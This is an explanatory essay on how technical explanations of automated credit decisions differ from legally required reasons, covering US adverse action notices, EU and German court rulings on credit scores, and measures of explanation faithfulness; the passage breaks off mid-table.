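# Misleading explanations of automated decisions: how technical accounts and legal reasons come apart

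## Three things people mean by explaining an automated decision

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. These models are formulas that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones. Law in the United States and the European Union often requires the organisation that uses the model (the decision-maker) to give reasons to the person it turns down (the affected person). The decision-maker can usually give reasons, but they may sound right and still misstate what the decision was based on. Even a correct technical account may not meet the legal requirement. Part of the problem is that "explanation" can mean at least three different things.

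### One refusal, three answers

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes an applicant from simulated credit-bureau records. She recently fell badly behind on a debt, which is called a serious delinquency, and she is using 53 per cent of the credit available on her cards and similar accounts. The lender's model uses her record to estimate how likely she is to default. The estimate is above the lender's limit, so the lender turns her down, and she wants to know why.

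An analyst who knows the model can give the applicant a causal account of which parts of her record moved the model's score, in which direction and by how much. When she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, her delinquency accounts for the largest part of the gap in scores.

The lender's lawyer would give her a justification, an argument that the rules permitted or required the refusal, regardless of what caused it. According to Yeung and Weller's *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (2018), such an argument must show that the decision-maker had authority to decide, that no forbidden factor influenced the decision, and that the outcome is lawful. A public body must also show that it followed the proper procedure. For this applicant, the lawyer might argue that the lending policy sets a maximum risk, that a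 lender may lawfully consider payment history, that her history is recorded correctly, and that her risk exceeds the maximum.

In the United States, she actually gets a letter called an adverse action notice, in which a creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms must list the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In the sample for lenders that use credit scoring, the lender tells the applicant that her information "did not score a sufficient number of points" and adds four short phrases, such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience". Our applicant would probably read "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which comes from the checklist of stock reasons in the same appendix.

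People want these answers for different purposes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that the builders of a system ask whether it is working as intended. The person on the receiving end is more likely to ask whether she was treated fairly, or what she could do differently next time. A causal account suits the builders' question, and the question about fairness calls for a justification. The letter has to serve someone who may be asking about fairness or about what to do next time, and it has only a few words for each factor.

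### How the answers come apart

A causal account of a decision can be accurate without justifying the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an explanation in which an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection. If the law forbids the lender to count age that way, an accurate account makes the lender's position worse, because it shows that the lender did so.

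A justification can also be valid when it doesn't describe what caused the decision. Suppose the lending policy rules out anyone with a recent serious delinquency, but the model's score went over the limit mostly because of card balances. The lender can still cite the delinquency, which is on file and would have been a lawful and sufficient ground, even though it is not why the lender refused. This is a rationalisation, a plausible reason for a decision that the decision-maker made for a different reason. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows this, because it defines justification as showing why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. Yeung and Weller are stricter. They hold that a legal justification typically needs to include an explanation, with the factors the decision-maker took into account and their weight. *The Case Against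 Explainability* (2023) likewise treats explanation as a part of justification. Legal theorists disagreed about the same question in relation to judges long before it was raised about software.

Some writers also use "justification" for the model as a whole. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the word for the question of whether applying the model to everyone is defensible. It holds developers and authorities responsible for showing that it is, and leaves the affected person to find an error in a single decision. A lender could use good statistics to show that its model is defensible and still be wrong about our applicant.

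The letter can name the right factor and still leave a false picture. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, cite a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those who had been there from a year and a half to about three and a half years. Scores did not return to 39 before seven and a half years. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rules, a lender may write "length of residence" and need not describe how or why the factor counted. An applicant two years into a tenancy would have scored twelve points less than someone who had moved in last month, yet she would naturally take those words to mean that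 she had not stayed long enough.

Taylor's other example, a hypothetical, shows the difference between the letter and the justification. Eight features each carry some points, and an applicant falls one point short of the pass mark. Since a small gain on any feature would have changed the result, all eight are principal reasons for the refusal. But the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender picks four, with no basis in the arithmetic for choosing which. The refusal itself may be justified, because the total was below the pass mark. But Selbst and Barocas note that under Regulation B, the federal rule behind these notices, it is not enough to tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score.

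### Why some models resist reading

A model's inputs, such as income, card balances or the age of the credit file, are called features. The model combines them into a score, and the lender sets a cut-off. In a worked example in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the lender approves a card application only if the estimated chance of default is 25 per cent or less. Credit scores often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. On this scale, a rise in the chance of default from 10 to 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 9 becoming 1 to 4) adds 0.81.

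On a traditional scorecard each feature has its own points, and anybody can see how many it contributed to the score. But the points are fixed, so, as Sudjianto and Burakov explain, an applicant using 85 per cent of her credit gets the same points for it whether she has a spotless fifteen-year file or a two-year file with recent overdue accounts. A gradient-boosted model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, can tell these cases apart because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. They built their simulation so that the age of a credit file counts for or against the applicant depending on how much of her credit she uses, an effect that a points table with one row for file age cannot represent.

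When a model has many such dependencies, nobody can work through the model in their head. Selbst and Barocas call such a model "inscrutable" and distinguish this from "nonintuitive", which can apply to very simple rules. They borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit she eats for breakfast. The rule is nonintuitive because nobody can say why it should work, even though anyone can follow it. Making a model easier to read doesn't explain why its rules should work.

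Full access to the model doesn't settle the causal account either, because each factor's contribution to a score depends on the baseline used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov compared their applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average. Her card use then replaced the delinquency as the largest contribution, although her record and the model were unchanged. Two honest analysts could therefore give different main reasons in her letter.

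### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) sorts the technical responses into two. The first response is to build models that people can read directly, such as point systems short enough to memorise. Readability depends on the reader, though. Górski counts logistic regression, the standard formula behind scorecards, as inherently understandable, but only to somebody with some training. The second response is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards.

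Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. Explaining a black box usually means building a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. Where the two models behave differently, the explanation describes a model that did not make the decision.

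Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share of the model's output. In the card example above, the age of the applicant's credit history accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between a declined application and a reference case, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year accounted for about 31 per cent.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to change for the decision to be different. In Górski's example, a loan applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had been 50 or younger. This might help her in court, but she can't use it to qualify for the loan because she can't change her age.

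In a self-explanation, a language model (a system trained to produce text) writes reasons for its own answer, before or after giving it. The explanation can read much like a loan officer's note, but its fluency is not evidence that the factors it mentions affected the answer.

The principal reasons in a credit notice are closely related to counterfactual explanations. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls both "feature-highlighting" explanations because each picks out a few features that matter to the decision, though they define what matters differently.

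### From credit notices to a right to explanation

American credit notices go back to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s. Congress wanted them to alert consumers, teach them how to do better next time and discourage discrimination. The scoring systems that Selbst and Barocas describe from that period gave each item of information some points and added them up, and the CFPB's guidance still suits such systems. One method it accepts for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed, which takes only subtraction on a scorecard. A gradient-boosted model has no separate points to subtract, so someone has to calculate them by another method, and methods differ. Credit models still appeared to be fairly simple in 2018, though, probably because of the notice laws, and Górski cites research in which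 banks prefer simple models that are accurate enough.

The argument in Europe began with the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU passed in 2016 and which took effect in May 2018. It entitles people subject to significant automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read this as a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered that the regulation created no right to an explanation of a specific decision, and Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that such a right would be much use even if it existed. Selbst and Barocas, who list these positions, thought the debate had stalled over what the phrase meant. The EU has since added explanation duties to its laws on consumer credit and on AI, without making it much clearer what an explanation must contain. Researchers are still trying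 to reconcile lawyers' demands with engineers'. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists five technical and five legal properties that explanations ought to have and maps how they depend on one another.

In 2017, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center examined what American law requires of people who have to explain a decision. Their paper, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues), reports that the law varies a great deal in when it requires an explanation but rather little in what the explanation must contain. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases were decided differently.

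They argued that none of these requires looking inside the model, just as explaining a human decision doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. To find out whether race played a part in a loan decision, a tester can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, the law requires no further detail. They concluded that explanations that meet the standard now expected of humans should generally be technically feasible, if sometimes onerous. They also saw an advantage for machines, because software can store its inputs and repeat a decision exactly, while people are notoriously unreliable about their own reasons after the event.

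Their design keeps the explanation system separate from the model. A tester gives both the same case and small variations on it, then counts how often their predictions agree. The group acknowledged that someone has to decide in advance which terms an explanation may use, and has to keep the data from each decision. If nobody recorded age, nobody can later identify which inputs stood in for it. The check can also miss wrong reasons, at least where it compares only approvals and refusals. For an applicant far below the pass mark, no small change alters the result, so an explanation system that always predicts "refuse" will agree with the model every time, whatever reason it gives.

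Selbst and Barocas objected on other grounds a year later. Most of the laws in question exist so that somebody can judge the basis of a decision against norms such as non-discrimination or due process. Readers given a list of influential factors have to make that judgment by intuition, according to whether each factor sounds like a good reason. Intuition works for obviously good or bad reasons but fails for the strange but real patterns that make machine learning worth using. Górski draws a stronger conclusion for dealings between companies and consumers. He would read the right to an explanation there as including a right to a justification, with the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

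## What the law requires a stated reason to be

Legislators and courts have set different standards for the reasons a decision-maker gives an affected person. A reason can be true of the model, meaning that it names what the decision depended on; it can be understandable to the person who reads it; and it can give her something definite to dispute if she challenges the decision. A reason can meet some of these standards but not others. The model's complete formula would be true, but few applicants could follow it. The phrase "length of residence" is true and easy to read, but it gives an applicant little to dispute.

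| Law | Must it be true of the model? | Must the person be able to understand it? | Must it help her challenge the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Regulation B | Yes, expressly | In part: reasons must be specific, but need not describe how a factor counted | No |
| EU: data protection regulation, as the Court of Justice reads it | Yes: it must describe what the organisation "actually applied" | Yes | Yes, this is its main purpose |
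| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Implied | Yes | Yes: she can also ask for a review |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Implied | Yes | Only according to the preamble |
| United Kingdom: safeguards of 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | She can contest the decision, but the safeguards don't mention an explanation |

"Implied" means that the text requires an explanation of the decision but does not say that it must be accurate. A court would probably reject a false explanation, but to do so it would have to interpret the text as requiring accuracy.

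### United States: accurate factors with little detail

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to credit, so it doesn't cover hiring decisions. A statement of reasons satisfies the Act only if it gives the specific reasons for the refusal, and Regulation B adds that these must include the principal ones. Under the same provision, section 9(b)(2), a lender can't simply refer to its internal standards or policies, according to a post that quotes it on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff.

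The CFPB's official comments on this provision contain the most explicit requirement of truth in any of these laws. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score may cite only factors the system scored, and may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

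In the earlier example of a rationalisation, the lender cites a serious delinquency although the score depended mostly on card balances. A letter that left out the balances would omit a principal reason, so the lender would breach the regulation even though it could justify the refusal.

The comments are equally strict when a lender combines a scoring model with human review. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses it after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band that leads to neither approval nor refusal, and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore has to know which stage the applicant failed as well as which facts counted against her.

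Under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must send the applicant up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The CFPB doesn't accept these factors as the lender's reasons for refusing credit, because they explain the score and the lender may have refused for some other reason.

A lender also may not tick whichever stock reason comes closest. Another post on BankersOnline quotes an example from the notes to the CFPB's sample letters, in which a lender counts references from banks but not from finance companies. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who got the broader phrase might collect references that the lender would ignore.

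The regulation doesn't specify how to test whether a reason is accurate. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the rules as requiring faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly represents what the model's output depended on. They also show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The CFPB also gives lenders some choice in how they select the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant with all applicants instead of those who narrowly passed, or use any method that gives substantially similar results, so the choice of method affects which reasons the applicant receives.

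Regulation B does much less to ensure that the applicant understands the reasons, since the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. The regulation also gives her no right to make the lender reconsider. But she can apply again, dispute an error in her credit file under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, or sue if she suspects discrimination.

### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

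For a few years, the CFPB also applied these rules explicitly to machine learning. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check how good the approximation is. A second circular, in 2023, covered lenders that use data from outside the usual credit file. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of her spending, "purchasing history" would probably be too general a reason, and the lender would have to say more specifically what spending counted against her.

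The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The comments on accuracy and on omitted reasons remain in effect, and they contain no exception for complicated models, so a lender still can't use the difficulty of explaining its model as an excuse. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's warning about post-hoc explanations and its view of how specific a reason must be when it is based on a consumer's purchases. A lender that wants to give "purchasing history" as a reason now has more room to argue that this is specific enough.

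In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. The largest change concerns the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The amended regulation states that the Act contains no such test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race or sex, intending to treat people differently. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, lists adverse action notices among the parts the CFPB left unchanged.

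The notice duty hasn't changed, but a notice is now less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses several applicants of the same national origin and cites length of residence in its letters. Before July, they could argue that this factor shut out people like them and that the lender didn't need it. Under the amended regulation, they have to show that the lender meant to exclude them. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted, so the applicants won't learn much about its intentions from the letters.

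Applicants may still be able to sue over a lending policy's discriminatory effects. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims for mortgages and other housing-related credit, that some states have similar laws for other loans, and that a court could reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

In National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 May, two non-profit groups and two consultancies asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB's rule. One of the consultancies, SolasAI, makes software that detects and explains bias in credit models, and both consultancies say they have lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs argue that Congress wrote the Act to cover effects as well as intentions. According to the complaint, the CFPB's main answer is that the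 best reading of the Act's wording excludes claims based on effects, so there is no need to consider the Act's purpose. The plaintiffs also object that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and that its acting director has no lawful authority to issue rules. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

### European Union: who has to explain a credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

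Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access. If she asks, the organisation must tell her that it makes automated decisions of this kind and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about their significance and expected consequences for her. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble and doesn't create rights by itself. This is largely why scholars disagreed for years about whether a right to explanation existed.

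The outcome of the first big case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), depended on who had made the decision. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

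The German court that heard her case saw that she could be left without an explanation from anyone if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the credit bureau, which has the information.

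### The Austrian phone contract

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Langenbucher and Bauer add in *Explaining Credit Scores* that when the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet about her score, it sent her one showing excellent creditworthiness. The operator had presumably received a different score, so her first explanation, though easy to understand, could not account for the refusal.

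An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a consumer, CK, meaningful information. The dispute then moved to enforcement, because it was still unclear what the firm had to disclose. The administrative court in Vienna referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

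An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data from which it built each feature, exactly how the model turned features into a score, and the value of each feature for this customer. It should also give the ranges of raw data that would have led to the same feature values, and a list of other people it had scored under the same rules. With this information, someone with the right training could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's.

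The CJEU required less, although it recognised what the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF describes as a genuine right to an explanation. Under the judgment, as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, the customer may demand an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach a specific result. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and how. "Actually applied" is close to the American "actually considered or scored". A general leaflet on credit scoring would not be enough, nor would a plausible account of how the firm might have reached her result.

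Unlike the CFPB, the Court requires the firm to explain how it used the data, in a concise and intelligible form. It connected this requirement to Article 22, because the person needs the information to express her point of view and contest the decision. For the same reason, it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that a firm could tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, a bureau might tell her that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. The Court wrote only that this could be appropriate, and it is still open whether such statements are always enough.

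Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that the ruling helps consumers. An ordinary customer can't use a formula, but an expert could translate it for her or find the mistake in it, and the Court's approach excludes the expert. It also leaves the firm as the only party able to run the model. The firm can then pick the variations that make its decision look best, and neither the customer nor an outside observer can easily tell. Langenbucher and Bauer would let a neutral public body inspect the model and write the explanations. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, because the Court requires a true explanation but gives the customer few ways to check that she has received one.

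### How far trade secrets limit the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were trade secrets, as SCHUFA had in the earlier case. The CJEU agreed that trade secrets deserve protection but did not let firms decide for themselves what to withhold. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

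The conflict may also be smaller than the firms suggest. Langenbucher and Bauer distinguish between explaining how the whole model works, which could reveal a trade secret, and explaining one person's score, which usually does not reveal enough to reconstruct the model.

As a side effect, the procedure gives a judge or regulator material for checking the explanation. But it starts only when a firm claims secrecy. If a firm sends a selective explanation without claiming secrecy, no outsider has to examine the model unless the person sues or the authority opens its own investigation.

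### German courts apply the rulings

One court soon turned the CJEU's standard into precise instructions. In LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to list the scores it had sent to banks about the claimant, the stored data behind each score, and what the score would have been without each item of data. If several similar items made no difference individually, the bureau had to group them and give the score without the whole group. Grouping prevents a misleading explanation when, for example, either of two overdue bills is enough to lower a person's score. Removing only one bill changes nothing, so reporting on each separately would suggest that neither had mattered.

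Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases involving SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent the people in these cases letters with their scores, rating levels and the types of data it had used. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more. The federal court set those judgments aside and, as n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported, sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

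SCHUFA won the appeals because the duty to explain doesn't arise for every score. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the duty arises only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract, and the affected person has to prove this. But the court requires her to show only that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that a decision against her followed soon afterwards. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. This presumption is important because an outsider can rarely know how much weight a bank gave to a score.

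The written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that where the duty arises, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If the right applies, the 2023 letters were inadequate.

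SCHUFA calculates a "base score" that only consumers see, alongside the scores it sends to companies. In the ruling, the judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score. Even a perfect explanation of the base score could mislead a consumer about why a bank refused her, because the bank saw a different score.

The Dresden court must now decide the other point, which is how much detail SCHUFA has to give. The federal court referred in its reasons to types of data, such as past payment defaults or credit use in general, whereas the Bayreuth court wanted a figure for each item. An explanation by type could be accurate without telling someone with three recorded defaults which of them to dispute. SCHUFA has meanwhile introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, but these cases concern the old letters.

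### Newer EU duties for credit and for AI

The new Consumer Credit Directive covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the model's result. The consumer can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender has these duties even if a bureau supplied the score, so it may have to get information from the bureau that it never needed before.

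From 20 November 2026, the rules apply through the laws that each member state passes to carry out the directive. Some states missed the deadline for passing these laws. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that a committee of the German parliament was still reporting on the government's bill in April 2026, almost five months after the deadline.

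Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends beyond credit to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision. As with the directive, she has this right even if a human took the final decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

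"Main elements of the decision" could mean more than the model's main inputs. If an agency refuses a benefit partly because of a risk score, the main elements might include the legal conditions it thought the claimant failed to meet. Including them would bring the explanation closer to a justification. The article doesn't settle this. It also doesn't mention challenging the decision, although the preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

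The date when Article 86 will take practical effect is also uncertain. The article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in question. That chapter, which does not include Article 86, contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Under the proposal, people would have a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems before the rules for identifying those systems applied. Decision-makers would have an obvious argument for refusing requests until then.

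### United Kingdom: a right to contest without a stated right to reasons

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have more freedom to make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, safeguards in force since 5 February 2026 require organisations to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

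The safeguards don't require the organisation to give reasons, name the factors that counted or describe how the model used the applicant's data. They also don't require the "information about the decision" to be accurate or detailed. A firm could argue that it need only tell the applicant that a computer refused her application. The safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, but the EU's two newer laws still do. Public bodies have further duties under administrative law, which restricts reasons that an authority makes up afterwards.

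Under the UK's version of the GDPR, British applicants still have the older right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may take the CJEU's 2025 ruling into account but don't have to follow it. An applicant who wants the kind of explanation the Austrian phone customer won would have to request it under the right of access, and might have to persuade a judge to interpret "meaningful information" as the CJEU did.

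## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

A person refused credit can't tell from the letter whether its reasons are true of the model, because a false reason can be as convincing as a true one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should stop confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output.

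They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because one that made no sense would at least give the judge a reason to be suspicious.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a language model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as a positive review. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", as most readers would. The model also depends on these words. With only those two words as input, its score for "positive" is 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one.

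An explanation can also be faithful but baffling. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained a decision tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses. The tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, so a list of those pixels accurately shows what it checked. But the pixels appear as a few dots scattered across the whole picture, where a person would expect the shapes to be highlighted.

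*ERASER*, a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), provides an example of the opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but false. In one task, a model read reports of clinical trials and judged whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed some outcome. Doctors had marked the passages that supported the right answer. The model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that set how much it draws on each word, matched the doctors' marks far better than the other explanations did, scoring 0.51 on a scale where random numbers got 0.01 and a perfect match gets 1. But deleting the words with the most attention changed the model's confidence by only 0.002, hardly more than deleting random words, so the weights revealed almost nothing about how the model read the report.

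Some explanations are neither faithful nor plausible. For film reviews like the one above, another common method sometimes highlights words such as "a" and "movie". Basu and Chakraborty examined four such cases, and in each, random sets of words preserved the model's score at least as well as the highlighted words did.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that high fidelity means only that an explanation captures how the model currently decides. A faithful explanation doesn't improve the model, which may still rely on evidence its builders never meant it to use.

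### Why human judgement measures only plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good can't measure its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't know how the model works, so they have nothing to compare it with and can only judge whether the reasons sound good.

Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote down in advance, like the doctors' marks, has the same defect. It favours explanations that match what the model ought to have done. If a lender's model refuses someone by mistake, a faithful explanation should describe the mistake, so that explanation would score badly in such a comparison.

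Researchers also test whether people make better decisions when they have the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why this test doesn't establish faithfulness either. The system highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they make better decisions even though every explanation they see is false.

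Measurements support the distinction. Basu and Chakraborty compared how well the words highlighted for three language models matched human choices with how well they did on a test of faithfulness, and found no detectable correlation. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, and they used only one task. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* similarly reports that, in experiments on image models, changes that made explanations more plausible did not consistently make them more faithful.

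A model's explanations need to be checked separately from its accuracy and fairness. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which rights the applicants said had been violated. They added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations. Accuracy and fairness between groups stayed about the same, but the explanations became less faithful on one standard measure in all five training runs. A version of the penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

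Human ratings are still useful because European law requires an explanation to be understandable as well as true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses them to check that more faithful explanations have not become less plausible.

### Three ways to measure faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness work by changing the facts that mattered according to the explanation and checking whether the model's output changes. In the formulas below, x is the application, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the outcome (here, refusal), and R is the set of facts named in the explanation.

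DeYoung and colleagues defined two of the most widely used measures:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the named facts. A large fall is good because it means the model relied on them. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the named facts. Despite the name, a small fall is better because it means those facts were nearly enough to produce the result.

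Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for feature attributions:

Infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers and I is a change to the input. To get φ·I, the tester multiplies each number by the change in its input and adds up the results. This gives the change in score that the explanation predicts, which the rest of the formula compares with the actual change. Suppose an explanation gives a missed payment 12 points, and so predicts that the score will fall by 12 if that entry is removed. If the score falls by only 5, the error is 7, which is squared to give 49. The tester averages the squared errors over many changes, and a lower average is better.

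Deleting almost any words from a text will lower a model's score, so the size of the drop can be hard to interpret on its own. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with random sets of the same number of words. In their English tests that deleted words, the explanations did worse than the random sets in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method.

### A case in which the measures disagree

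Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which these measures conflict. Their model has four abstract features, which can stand for four bad entries in a credit file: a missed payment, high card use, a short credit history and several recent inquiries. The tester removes an entry by replacing it with a clean one. A higher score means a stronger case for refusal.

| Bad entries left in the file | Score |
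|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| Card use and short history | 7 |
| Short history and inquiries | 6 |
| Missed payment and inquiries | 5 |
| Missed payment and card use | 1 |

Suppose explanation A names card use and the short history, while explanation B names the short history and the inquiries.

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
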